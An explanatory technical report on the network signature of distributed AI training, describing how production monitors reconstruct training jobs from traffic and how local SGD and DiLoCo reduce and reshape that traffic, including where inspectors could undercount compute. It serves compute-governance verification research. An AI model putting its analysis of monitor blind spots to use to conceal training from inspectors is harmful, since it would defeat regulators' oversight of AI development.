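# How Communication-Efficient Training Weakens the Network Signature of AI Training

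## How synchronized training appears on a network

Training a large AI model is one calculation spread over many chips, often thousands in a single building. The chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results, and they usually do so at every training step, every few seconds or faster, for weeks. The network traffic therefore comes in large bursts, at regular intervals, among the same machines. Engineers who run these clusters see this pattern mainly as a nuisance because the bursts congest their switches, but a cloud provider or an inspector could use it to recognize training without access to the customer's code or data.

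*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that many proposals for governing AI through its hardware implicitly assume that someone can tell when a developer is training a model. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list communication patterns among the signs of large-scale training, along with the number of chips and how steadily they run at peak throughput.

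But the rhythm comes from one way of organizing training. Researchers have devised other methods for training over slow or unreliable links, in which chips exchange updates less often, in compressed form, or without waiting for one another. The *synchronization signature* is the set of traits in network traffic that reveal chips repeatedly combining their training updates. How much the other methods weaken it depends on what those traits are and where an observer looks for them.

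### A training step and its gradient

A language model contains several billion numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure the error in its predictions. They then work backwards through the model to calculate, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. Together, these values form the gradient. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to shift each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient has one value per parameter, so it is about as large as the model itself.

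Training a modern language model on a single chip would take far too long. Most AI training runs on chips called graphics processors, or GPUs. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that one GPU would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Data parallelism is the standard way to divide training among several workers. Each worker holds a copy of the model, processes different data and computes its own gradient. The workers then average their gradients and all apply the same average, which keeps the copies identical. They compute this average with an all-reduce, an operation in which every participant contributes numbers and receives their sum or average. A worker can be one chip or, if the model does not fit in one chip's memory, a group of chips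 that together hold a copy.

An all-reduce happens once per parameter update, and an update may cover more than one batch. In a worked example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs train a model of 128 million parameters. Each GPU processes two batches and adds up the gradients before joining an all-reduce over 256 megabytes.

Large training runs also divide the model itself. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer among several chips and mostly stays inside one server, because the chips must exchange results several times per layer. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different chips and sends smaller messages between servers as data moves from one group to the next. The gradient exchange in data parallelism is the largest transfer on the network. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues,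 2025), which describes production training at ByteDance, puts the data-parallel volume for a model of 7 billion parameters at 2 gigabytes and the pipeline volume at 30 megabytes.

### How much data an all-reduce moves

The crude way to average gradients is for every worker to send its whole gradient to every other worker. With N workers and a gradient of M bytes, each worker then sends (N − 1) × M bytes, which quickly becomes impractical as N grows.

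Ring all-reduce is a widely used alternative. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr, 2026) describes its steps. The N workers form a logical ring, and each splits its gradient into N equal chunks. In each of the first N − 1 rounds, every worker sends one chunk to the next worker, which adds its own values for that chunk and passes the sum on in the following round. Each worker then holds the complete sum of one chunk. Over another N − 1 rounds, the workers store and forward these finished chunks around the ring until every worker has all of them.

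So a worker sends one chunk of M/N bytes in each of 2(N − 1) rounds:

data sent per worker = 2(N − 1) × M/N = [2(N − 1)/N] × M

The factor in brackets is 1 for two workers and 1.75 for eight, and it approaches 2 as more workers are added. According to the survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020), Patarasuk and colleagues proved in 2009 that no all-reduce algorithm makes better use of bandwidth. So as long as the workers do the adding themselves, rearranging the exchange will not reduce the amount of data sent. The remaining options are to send fewer numbers, send less precise ones, or send them less often.

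An example with round, purely illustrative numbers shows the scale. Take a model of 10 billion parameters and 2 bytes for each entry of the gradient:

- The update is 10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 GB.
- With 8 workers, each sends 2 × 7/8 × 20 GB = 35 GB per step, and receives as much.
- If a step takes 2 seconds, that averages 17.5 gigabytes, or 140 gigabits, per second for each worker (140 Gb/s).

With 64 workers instead of eight, each would send 39.4 GB. An observer who measures the volume per worker in a plain ring can therefore estimate the size of the update but learns almost nothing about the number of workers.

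The formula roughly matches measurements. Avesani and colleagues trained a small model on up to seven machines with one GPU each, joined by 10 Gb/s links, and recorded the packets. The all-reduce took 170 milliseconds per step with two workers, 250 with four and 340 with seven. By the formula, the data per worker should grow by 50% from two workers to four and by 71% from two to seven. The measured times grew by 47% and 100%. With seven workers, the time presumably grew more than the data because adding workers also adds rounds and waiting.

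Some training jobs exchange data more than once per step. A common variant, sharded data parallelism, saves memory by storing only a slice of the model on each chip and fetching the rest when a calculation needs it. In its fullest form, it moves about 1.5 times as much data as standard data parallelism. In a simplified picture, this traffic comes in three phases per step: before the forward pass, before the backward pass and after the backward pass.

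### Five traits of the signature

*Total volume* is the amount of data a job sends over a long period. In the illustrative example, each worker sends 35 GB every two seconds, or about 1.5 petabytes a day. Few other uses of a computer send nearly as much, but an observer cannot tell from volume alone what the data is for.

*Peak rate* is the highest data rate during a transfer, as opposed to the average over the whole run. Suppose each worker in the example has a 400 Gb/s connection and does nothing else while it sends. Sending the 35 GB then takes 0.7 seconds, and the link is idle for the other 1.3 seconds. The peak is 400 Gb/s, while the average is still 140 Gb/s. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in production, with flows that switch on and off within milliseconds and can reach the full speed of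 the network card. According to *Alibaba HPN*, @Scale's summary of Alibaba's network design, general cloud computing produces millions of small flows, typically below 10 Gb/s, while training produces a few periodic flows of around 400 Gb/s per host.

Any figure for peak rate depends on the time window over which traffic is averaged. Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, found peaks more than 60 times the mean over 5-millisecond windows. They were training ResNet-50, an image model with only 25 million parameters, on a 100 Gb/s network, so the links were idle most of the time. That ratio does not apply to large language models. In the illustrative example, the peak-to-mean ratio cannot exceed 400/140, or about 2.9, and an observer who averages over a minute would see a steady 140 Gb/s.

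*Regular timing* arises because each step processes about the same amount of data, so the bursts recur at nearly constant intervals. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) attributes the stable traffic of large training jobs to this periodic exchange, in which equal-sized flows that reach gigabytes follow repeated paths. Luangsomboon and colleagues also found smaller bursts within each active period. The number of these bursts was related to the number of layers in the model, because the training software ran a separate all-reduce for each layer as the backward pass reached it.

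The next trait is a *stable set of communicating machines*. In a ring, each worker sends to one neighbour and receives from another throughout the run. In earlier measurements cited by He and colleagues, more than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no direct traffic. The groups are smaller than a run's total GPU count suggests. At Meta, a job on tens of thousands of GPUs may have only hundreds in its largest all-reduce, because other forms of parallelism also divide the work.

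Finally, the machines *act simultaneously*. The cluster's scheduler starts all the machines of a job together, and they must combine their gradients before any of them can go on, so the data-parallel groups synchronize at about the same time. In a ring, a worker also cannot start its next round until a chunk has arrived from its predecessor, so one slow machine delays its neighbours in turn. Fazel and colleagues modelled this with strongly random delays and found that, in a large ring of equally fast workers, each is idle about half the time during the all-reduce. The machines are therefore only loosely simultaneous on a scale of milliseconds, but they do act together on the scale of a whole step, since no worker can finish the all-reduce without every other worker's contribution.

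Training traffic can show some of the five traits without the others. In DiLoCo, for instance, workers train separately for many steps between exchanges, which greatly reduces total volume, but each remaining burst can still be as fast as the link allows.

Inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, can match some of these traits. Many services process a prompt on one group of chips and write the answer on another, which requires sending a cache of intermediate results between them. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, calculate that a prompt of 100,000 tokens to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, produces a 48 GB cache. Sending it would fill a 400 Gb/s link for 960 milliseconds, a bigger burst than the one in the training example. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) documents that inference spread over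 several chips also uses collective operations. Inference differs from training mostly in timing. A cache transfer starts when the chips finish a particular prompt, and prompts arrive when users send them. According to *Shift Parallelism* (2025), chatbot prompts arrive one or a few at a time, while bulk jobs send thousands to millions at once. Inference traffic can therefore be very bursty without a common step causing the bursts.

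### Three places to observe

An observer can take measurements at the switches inside a worker's cluster, on the links between workers or sites, or from counters on the machines themselves. The same job can look quite different from each of these places.

Switches inside a cluster carry the traffic between servers, such as pipeline messages, slices of a sharded model and gradient chunks. Operators commonly log this traffic as flow records, which give the endpoints, start time, size and duration of each transfer but not its content. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used such records to reconstruct the timelines of production training jobs. Traffic that stays inside a server never reaches the switch. This includes most tensor-parallel traffic and, at Meta, all traffic from any job that uses fewer than eight GPUs. Avesani and colleagues note that standard tools can often capture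 traffic between servers on Ethernet-based networks, but that the links inside a server are hard to inspect without special hardware.

What an inspector can detect also depends on which switch they monitor. Meta runs two networks in its training clusters, a backend that carries the exchanges between GPUs and a frontend for loading data, saving copies of the model and logging. An inspector with access only to the frontend would miss the gradient traffic. Even on the backend, a switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. Identifying the full group of machines therefore requires combining records from many switches.

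The links between workers, or between sites, carry much less. Suppose four of the eight workers in the example are in one building and four are in another, and the ring crosses between the buildings once in each direction. Of the 280 GB the workers send per step, 210 GB stays within the two buildings and 35 GB crosses each way. An observer on the connecting link still records regular bursts, but only between two or a few addresses, and can't tell how many chips are behind them. Communication-efficient training also has its largest effect on these links. A worker may itself be a cluster of hundreds of chips, which exchange data with each other at every step no matter how rarely the cluster contacts the others. Traffic between sites can therefore fall while the switches inside each site carry as much as before.

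Counters on the machines measure things like the bytes a network card has sent or the power a chip draws, and they can cover activity that never leaves a server. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* separates training from inference using physical readings that Nvidia's chips always provide, without slowing the chips. But a byte counter doesn't record addresses, so an observer has to line up readings from many machines by time to establish that a stable set of them acts together. A counter read once a minute cannot show individual two-second steps. The readings also come from hardware that the party under inspection may control, so O'Gara and colleagues want them signed inside a secure part of the chip and list tampering with the meters among the possible attacks.

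## What network monitors have recognized in production

A company that rents out GPUs usually can't look inside its customers' jobs. When a job slows down, the company has to work out whether a cable, a switch or the customer's code is at fault, and network traffic is one of the few things it can measure without the customer's help. Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud have both built monitors that infer from traffic how customers have organized their training jobs. These two systems are the best public evidence of how much the synchronization signature reveals on real clusters, although neither company was looking for hidden training.

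### Rebuilding a job from flow records

Jiang and colleagues, of Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, have run LLMPrism on a production training platform since October 2024. It uses mirrored flow records, which contain information about passing traffic that the network copies to a separate system. Customers therefore install nothing, and their jobs run as before.

The first task is to find out which machines are working on the same job. If two network cards exchange flows, they probably are, and so is any card that exchanges flows with either of them. Tracing these flows from card to card can still miss part of a job, because some of its traffic never reaches a switch. In a common cluster layout, a GPU uses the network only to reach GPUs in the same position in other servers, and its other traffic travels over the links inside its own server. A job on 64 servers with eight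 GPUs each may then appear as eight unconnected groups. A provider can join them because it knows which cards are in which server.

LLMPrism then finds the boundaries between training steps with change-point detection, a statistical technique that scans a series of measurements for abrupt changes in pattern. In training traffic, these changes occur when a dense run of transfers pauses or resumes. The technique doesn't need the step length in advance.

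The system then uses flow sizes to decide whether each pair of communicating GPUs is exchanging data-parallel or pipeline traffic. Pipeline stages pass on the same amount of intermediate data for every batch, so a pipeline pair tends to produce flows of one size. Gradients often travel in pieces of different sizes because a model's layers differ in size. A refinement step corrects the few pairs that are misclassified at first. This is possible because if A averages gradients with B, and B with C, then all three hold the same part of the model, and A and C have no reason to exchange pipeline messages.

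Finally, the monitor arranges these events into a timeline of the job. The data-parallel exchange comes at the end of each training step, the pipeline messages show when batches moved from one group of layers to the next, and the chips are presumably computing in the gaps. Engineers can use the timeline to find a slow step or a slow group of machines.

LLMPrism recognized 19 jobs from one minute of flows on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it classified 96% of communicating pairs correctly before the refinement and 100% after it. Its timelines were accurate to within 0.3%, or less than a tenth of a second on a 30-second step.

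None of these numbers is a detection rate for training. Huawei built the platform for training, so Jiang and colleagues didn't need to test whether a group of busy machines was training. To recognize a job, they had to identify which machines belonged to it. The first stage would presumably group the machines of an inference service too, since those also exchange flows. An inspector would want to know the false-alarm rate, the share of non-training observations that a detector wrongly classifies as training, and nobody can calculate that from a test without non-training traffic.

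### Inferring the structure from one-second averages

Alibaba Cloud's monitor works from much coarser data. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a training cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs and about 2,000 jobs running at once. The monitor uses the throughput of each network card, averaged over one second. Recording individual connections would require modifying the software inside customers' containers, which Alibaba avoids partly for privacy reasons.

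One-second averages are detailed enough here because a typical training step on this cloud takes about 30 seconds. In one job that Liu and colleagues plot, the averages rise to about 15 Gb/s in each burst and then fall almost to zero. The real peaks are close to the network card's full speed (200 or 400 Gb/s in the cluster they evaluated), but averaging over a second flattens them.

GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different copies do the same work on different data, so their network cards should send bursts of traffic in the same rhythm. Liu and colleagues look for this rhythm with a short-time Fourier transform, which calculates how strongly each frequency is present in successive stretches of a signal, and group cards with similar frequencies. They also use what they know about training jobs to constrain the groups, which should be roughly equal in size. That size must divide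 the total number of cards, and two cards in the same server can't be in the same group.

The number of GPUs in a group equals the number of copies of the model. If 512 GPUs fall into groups of eight, the job has eight copies, each spread over 64 GPUs. Delays between the bursts then reveal the order of the pipeline stages, because the same burst appears slightly earlier in the first stage than in the second.

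Alibaba uses this information to decide which connections to test for faults. In the 512-GPU example, each GPU communicates with only nine others, so the monitor can skip nearly all possible pairs. It found 4,816 network failures in six months, with a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 99.3%. Those percentages measure how well the system found broken network components, not how well it detected training. They are at most indirect evidence that it grouped the cards correctly.

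Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping can fail. Some customers start a cluster only to debug a model or a communication library, and new forms of parallelism produce traffic that the system doesn't recognize. This is a minor problem for a company looking for faulty cables, since it only requires some extra testing, but it is more serious for an inspector because the unfamiliar methods may be the ones the inspector needs to detect.

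Other monitors need more cooperation. *Seeing is believing* (2025) describes Pulse, which also infers the type of parallelism from network traffic but requires changes to the communication library that the customer's job uses. The Huawei and Alibaba systems are more relevant to inspection because they don't depend on the customer's code. They use the five traits as follows:

| Trait | Huawei Cloud | Alibaba Cloud |
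|---|---|---|
| Stable set of machines | Groups machines into jobs | Already knows each job's machines; assumes their roles stay fixed |
| Regular timing | Finds repeated step boundaries | Groups cards by the rhythm of their bursts |
| Simultaneous action | Aligns the steps of different machines in the timeline | Groups cards that act together and orders pipeline stages by their delays |
| Total volume | Uses the sizes of individual flows, not the total | Uses the pattern of throughput, not the total |
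| Peak rate | Not needed | Not needed; averaging hides it |

Neither system depends on total volume or peak rate, the two traits that make training traffic troublesome for network engineers. Both could still recognize a job that sent much less data, as long as the same machines kept exchanging it at every step.

### How regular the traffic is

Both monitors therefore depend on training traffic repeating itself closely. *CASSINI* (Rajasekaran, Ghobadi and Akella, 2023) provided good evidence that it does before either monitor was published. The paper measured common models on a small testbed of 24 servers, each with one GPU and a 50 Gb/s network card. A data-parallel job sent almost nothing during the forward pass and then a great deal during the backward pass and the all-reduce. One such job, training the image model VGG16, repeated this pattern every 255 milliseconds, of which 141 were quiet.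 A version of GPT-3 that combined data, pipeline and tensor parallelism had six busy phases per step instead of one, but these repeated too. The pattern stayed the same for as long as the training settings did.

Rajasekaran and colleagues then used this regularity to schedule two identical jobs over a shared link. They delayed one by 120 milliseconds so that each sent its data while the other was computing. Over 1,000 steps, the delay improved the 90th-percentile step time by a factor of 1.26, which would have been unlikely if the bursts had drifted much. Interleaved jobs are also harder for an observer to distinguish, because they fill each other's gaps and make the total load on the link look steadier than either job's traffic. The observer needs addresses to separate them.

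Larger models show the same repetition within a single training step. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured it in a GPT model with 145 billion parameters. Large jobs split each step's data into micro-batches, which pass through the pipeline one after another. With *m* micro-batches, a GPU goes through 2*m* similar blocks of communication, one for each forward and each backward pass. The durations of the tensor-parallel and pipeline transfers in these blocks stay consistent throughout training. The study also found that the model's architecture and parallel configuration are enough to predict which GPUs will exchange data and how much.

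*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* measures this stability. It counts traffic as steady when the flows in some part of the network transmit stably for a period of time. Real training traces were steady 98.82% of the time. In simulation, the figure was over 99% for a model like GPT-3 and about 97.5% for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token and must send tokens to the chips that hold those parameters.

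Each machine in Meta's production network communicates with few partners. In jobs on 128 GPUs, Gangidi and colleagues counted an average of four network connections per GPU for all-reduce traffic and 15 for all-to-all traffic, in which every participant sends different data to every other. Recommendation models use all-to-all exchanges heavily, so the number of partners depends on what a customer is training. Meta's broader statistics, from about 30,000 jobs in late 2023, are less useful here because they come from software traces, not from the network, and leave out language models, whose jobs were too large for the sample.

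Timing is also less regular in production than on a testbed. *Holmes*, another monitoring system, was developed from measurements over tens of thousands of GPUs, in which some training steps took more than twice the normal time. A detector that relied on bursts at exact intervals would have trouble with these steps. Change-point detection should work better because it looks for the edges of each step, whenever they occur.

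The quality of the records matters at least as much as the regularity of the traffic. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that a single organization used to develop language models. Monitoring took one reading every 60 seconds, so the paper warns that its figures may understate the peaks. The switch counters recorded only the total traffic in a section of the cluster. One job ran across two sections, but counters were available for only one of them. Another job shared its section with a second job, which inflated the total. Even a cluster's owners, who know what is running on it, therefore can't always attribute traffic to a job from byte counts alone.

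### Telling training from inference

No published classifier appears to separate training from inference by network traffic alone, even though people often propose network monitoring to verify AI development. It is therefore unclear how distinctive the training signature is.

Neither collective operations nor bursts are enough to identify training, because both also occur in inference. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) recorded collective operations in inference with DeepSeek V3, a large open model. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) measured requests, not network flows. It found that requests to most models arrive in clusters, and that for many of these models busy periods tend to follow busy periods.

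An inspector also can't tell training from inference by the type of network. GPU clusters commonly use remote direct memory access, or RDMA, which lets a network card read and write another machine's memory without involving its processor. Meta built its RDMA network for training, but inference also uses the technology. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system that sends the cache of each processed prompt over an RDMA network, while the exchanges needed to write the answer run over a separate network. An inspector who monitored only the RDMA network would see the irregular cache transfers, which look quite unlike an all-reduce. On the other network, the chips repeat similar exchanges as they generate each token, so inference traffic can also be periodic, with a much shorter period than a training step.

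ByteDance's recommendation systems are a harder case. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes a design in which a set of servers stores the model's parameters. Inference machines fetch parameters from these servers, and training machines also send updates back. An observer might find no all-reduce, and the clearest difference between training and inference would be the additional traffic towards the servers.

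The closest thing to a general test is a University of Cambridge study, *Application identification in data centres* (Popeanga, 2025). Popeanga found no earlier research on classifying application traffic inside data centres, and so recorded traffic on a testbed. Classifiers using up to 203 features of each flow identified three workloads with perfect accuracy: a social-network cache, a web application and a news-feed ranking program. None of these is AI training, and distinguishing three very different programs on one testbed is an easy test. Some of the features are also specific to TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, which RDMA networks like Meta's don't use for exchanges between GPUs.

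Other network classifiers are built for different tasks. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tests whether an eavesdropper can identify the model or the kind of prompt from encrypted traffic between users and a chatbot service. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) covers training in which many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server, but it assumes that training is happening and tries to identify the model's architecture. The classifiers that separate training from inference, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), use readings from the chips or their power supply instead of network traffic.

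Testing a network classifier properly would require flow records from both kinds of cluster, which outsiders rarely get. An inspector who didn't trust the operator's records would have to install separate equipment. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that devices copying traffic inside a data centre would add roughly 0.2–1.5% to its upfront cost, and that they would probably have to take random samples because the full volume is too large. Jiang and colleagues' results don't establish how well their method would work on such samples.

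They also report no job that synchronizes rarely. One minute of flow records covers thirty steps of two seconds each, or two steps at the pace typical of Alibaba's cloud. If workers exchanged updates only every half hour, most one-minute records would contain no traffic between them, and the grouping stage would list each worker as a separate job. The provider would need a record long enough to include one exchange to group the workers, and several exchanges to tell whether they synchronize at regular intervals.

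## What infrequent synchronization does to traffic

Workers can go half an hour without contact only if they can train usefully on their own. Local SGD is the simplest algorithm that lets them do so, and DiLoCo adapts it to language models. Both keep the basic arrangement of data parallelism, but the workers combine their updates much less often. Most of the effect on traffic can be calculated with arithmetic.

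### Local SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimizer. It computes the gradient on a small random sample of data, multiplies it by a number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. In local SGD, each worker does this on its own copy of the model. After every H steps, the workers average their copies and continue from the average.

Let θᵢ be the parameters of worker i, gᵢ the gradient it has just computed, η the learning rate and N the number of workers. An ordinary step is

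θᵢ ← θᵢ − η gᵢ

and every H-th step is

θᵢ ← (1/N) Σⱼ (θⱼ − η gⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the workers. If H = 1, the workers start each step from the same parameters, so averaging their copies gives the same result as averaging their gradients, and local SGD is just data parallelism. With a larger H, the copies drift apart between exchanges because each worker is following different data.

In *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, Stich (2018) proved that this drift can be harmless. The theorem concerns a function f, the average error over a set of examples, and makes these assumptions:

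- f is *L-smooth*: moving the parameters some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance.
- f is *μ-strongly convex*: it curves upwards by at least μ everywhere, like a bowl, and so has a single lowest point.
- The random error in each gradient has a variance of at most σ², and the mean squared length of a gradient is at most G².
- All workers sample from the same data, and the learning rate at step t is 4/[μ(a + t)], where the constant a is larger than both H and 16L/μ.

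Let D be the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. After T steps (with T at least as large as a), a weighted average of the workers' parameters over the whole run has an expected error above the minimum of at most a constant times

μa³D²/T³ + σ²/(μNT) + LG²H²/(μ²T²)

The first term comes from the starting point and vanishes fastest. The middle term comes from gradient noise, and adding workers reduces it just as in data parallelism. The last term comes from the workers' copies drifting apart between exchanges. It contains H² because the mean squared distance between the copies and their average is at most 4η²G²H². A worker moves roughly ηG per step and takes H steps between exchanges.

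Drift does little damage if its term is no larger than the noise term. Ignoring constants, that requires H² ≤ T/N, so H can grow with √(T/N), or with √(T/(Nb)) if each worker uses b examples per step. For eight workers, 100,000 steps and one example per step, the formula gives an H of about 112. Within this limit, local SGD asymptotically needs no more gradient calculations than data parallelism to reach a given error.

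### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for language models

The error of a language model isn't a bowl-shaped function of its parameters, and Stich gave no guarantee for functions of other shapes. The paper cites a result by Yu and colleagues that covers them, but that result allows H to grow only with T^(1/4)/N^(3/4). In the same example, this limit is about 4 instead of 112.

Even for bowl-shaped functions, the theorem doesn't show whether local SGD is a good use of rare exchanges. Stich compared it with data parallelism that synchronizes at every step. *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?* (Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues, 2020), which Stich co-wrote, compares it with a method that communicates just as rarely. In this baseline, each worker computes H gradients without moving its parameters, and then the workers average all the gradients and take one large step. Under typical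 noise, every earlier guarantee for local SGD on convex functions was weaker than the one for this simple method. Woodworth and colleagues proved that local SGD does better on quadratic functions and in some other convex cases, particularly with many workers and long intervals, but does worse in others.

An observer on the network couldn't tell the two methods apart, because both make one exchange of the same size for every H gradient calculations. The argument is about how much the model learns between exchanges.

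Language models also tend to train poorly with plain SGD. Developers usually use Adam or its variant AdamW, which set a separate step size for each parameter using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Cheng and Glasgow (2024), in *Convergence of Distributed Adaptive Optimization with Local Updates*, add that language models tend to have heavy-tailed noise, meaning occasional very large errors, and gradients that can change arbitrarily fast. A fixed L may therefore not exist. They gave the first proof that a local version of Adam can beat the baseline that synchronizes equally often, but only for weakly convex functions, whose downward curvature stays within a fixed limit.

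At equal precision, their version would also triple the size of each exchange, because the workers average both of Adam's running averages along with the parameters.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, avoid this extra traffic by leaving the running averages where they are. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each round t has four stages:

1. Every worker copies the shared model: θᵢ ← θ(t−1).
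2. Every worker takes H inner steps with AdamW on its own share of the data.
3. The workers calculate how far each copy has moved, Δᵢ = θ(t−1) − θᵢ, and average the results: Δ(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Δᵢ.
4. An outer step updates the shared model:

v(t) = β v(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − γ [Δ(t) + β v(t)]

Then the next round begins. Here θ(t) is the shared model after round t, γ is the outer learning rate, and v is the momentum, a running total in which older changes fade. The factor β sets how slowly they fade. Nesterov momentum differs from ordinary momentum in that it adds β v(t) to the newest change.

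The change Δᵢ is the old parameters minus the new ones, so that the outer step can subtract it like a gradient. If γ = 1 and β = 0, the outer step replaces the shared model with the average of the workers' copies, as in local SGD. Douillard and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and β = 0.9. If Δ were the same in every round, these settings would eventually make each outer step seven times as large as Δ, since 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7.

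Only the averaging in stage 3 needs the network. Once every worker has the average, each can calculate the same outer step itself. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), each worker also keeps its AdamW running averages between rounds, so those don't need to be sent either.

Existing theory covers the outer step only partly. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nesterov momentum in the outer step makes the drift terms shrink faster as the number of exchanges grows, but again only for convex functions and workers that sample the same data. For plain local SGD, the paper gives a best known bound in which doubling the number of exchanges shrinks the drift term by 37%, while doubling the steps between exchanges shrinks it by only 21%.

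None of this explains the intervals that developers use, which they clearly choose by experiment and not from a theorem. Douillard and colleagues' main experiment had eight workers, batches of 512 sequences, 64,000 inner steps and H = 500. For that setup, Stich's formula would give an H of about 4 if its unknown constant were 1. The constant could be large, so the formula and the experiment don't contradict each other.

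### The arithmetic of H

Suppose the eight workers in the running example switch to DiLoCo with H = 100, and an inner step still takes two seconds. The change Δᵢ has one value per parameter, just like a gradient. At 2 bytes per value it is again 20 GB, and in a ring all-reduce each worker again sends 35 GB. But now it does so every 200 seconds:

average rate = 35 GB × 8 bits per byte / 200 s = 1.4 Gb/s

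| H | Time between exchanges | Sent per exchange | Average rate | Sent per day | Possible peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 35 GB | 140 Gb/s | 1,512 TB | 400 Gb/s |
| 100 | 200 seconds | 35 GB | 1.4 Gb/s | 15 TB | 400 Gb/s |
| 500 | about 17 minutes | 35 GB | 0.28 Gb/s | 3 TB | 400 Gb/s |

Plain DiLoCo therefore divides the average by H and leaves the peak where it was. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describes the method in the same way. (Streaming DiLoCo, which sends the model in fragments at different times, lowers the peak as well.)

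With H = 100, the peak is about 286 times the average, compared with 2.9 times before. A 0.7-second burst followed by more than three minutes of silence is an easy pattern to notice, even with a crude instrument. A counter read once a minute would typically show about 4.7 Gb/s in one minute and almost nothing in the next two or three, instead of the steady 140 Gb/s of the original run.

The observer sees far fewer repetitions. A one-minute flow record like LLMPrism's would contain no DiLoCo exchange about 70% of the time, and ten minutes of records would contain only three.

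The peak can only reach 400 Gb/s if the link between workers is that fast, and people mostly use DiLoCo because their links are slower. At 4 Gb/s, sending the 35 GB takes 70 seconds. If the workers wait for the transfer, a full cycle lasts 270 seconds and the average is about 1 Gb/s, so the peak is only about four times the average. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe a real case in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*. They trained a model of 10 billion parameters on up to 14 machines across three continents, with at most 0.5 to 4 Gb/s between machines. The machines worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent one to seven minutes on an all-reduce, even with compressed data.

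DiLoCo workers could also send their changes to a central server instead of around a ring. The server would calculate the outer step and return the new model. Each of the eight workers would send and receive 20 GB, and the server would handle 160 GB in each direction. An observer would see a star instead of a ring, but the same machines would take part in every exchange. They would also still communicate at about the same time, because in plain DiLoCo no worker can start the next round until every worker's changes are in.

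### Traffic inside a worker

All of these savings are in traffic between workers. Douillard and colleagues note that a worker can use ordinary data and model parallelism for its inner steps. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team describes each worker as a smaller version of a conventional job. If a cluster has room for R copies of the model and the developer divides the cluster into M workers, each worker trains R/M copies, which synchronize at every step. Since those copies stay identical, they count as one copy in the outer step.

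If a cluster trains 512 copies of the 10-billion-parameter model as one data-parallel job with a single ring, each copy sends 39.9 GB per step. If the developer instead divides the cluster into eight DiLoCo workers of 64 copies each, every copy sends 39.4 GB per step to other copies in its worker. An inspector measuring at a switch inside a worker would see traffic fall by little more than 1%. Over 200 seconds, the 64 copies in one worker send each other 252,000 GB, while the worker sends 35 GB to the other workers.

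Monitors like those of Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud should therefore work much as they do now inside a large worker. But the monitor that Jiang and colleagues describe would report eight jobs of 64 copies instead of one job of 512, unless its records happened to include an outer exchange. An inspector could then underestimate how much computing power went into a single model.

When workers are small, a network observer has much less traffic to detect. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), each worker is a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, and the frequent exchanges run over the fast links inside that machine. INTELLECT-1 has the same layout. The per-step traffic never crosses a network switch, so the observer can see only the outer exchanges and whatever else the training software sends over the network.

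INTELLECT-1's software also had every machine send a short "heartbeat" message to a central store every two seconds, and it dropped any machine that sent none for six seconds. Many distributed programs do something similar, so heartbeats are poor evidence of training. They could still help an observer establish, between two bursts, that the machines belong to the same system.

A developer can't shrink workers indefinitely, because each must hold the whole model and the optimizer's data. A common rule of thumb for training with AdamW is 16 bytes of memory per parameter. By that rule, a model of 10 billion parameters needs 160 GB and fits in one server with eight 80 GB GPUs. A model of a trillion parameters would need 16 TB, or at least 25 such servers per worker. Those servers would have to exchange data at every step, though the traffic might be pipeline messages or slices of a sharded model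 instead of an all-reduce between full copies.

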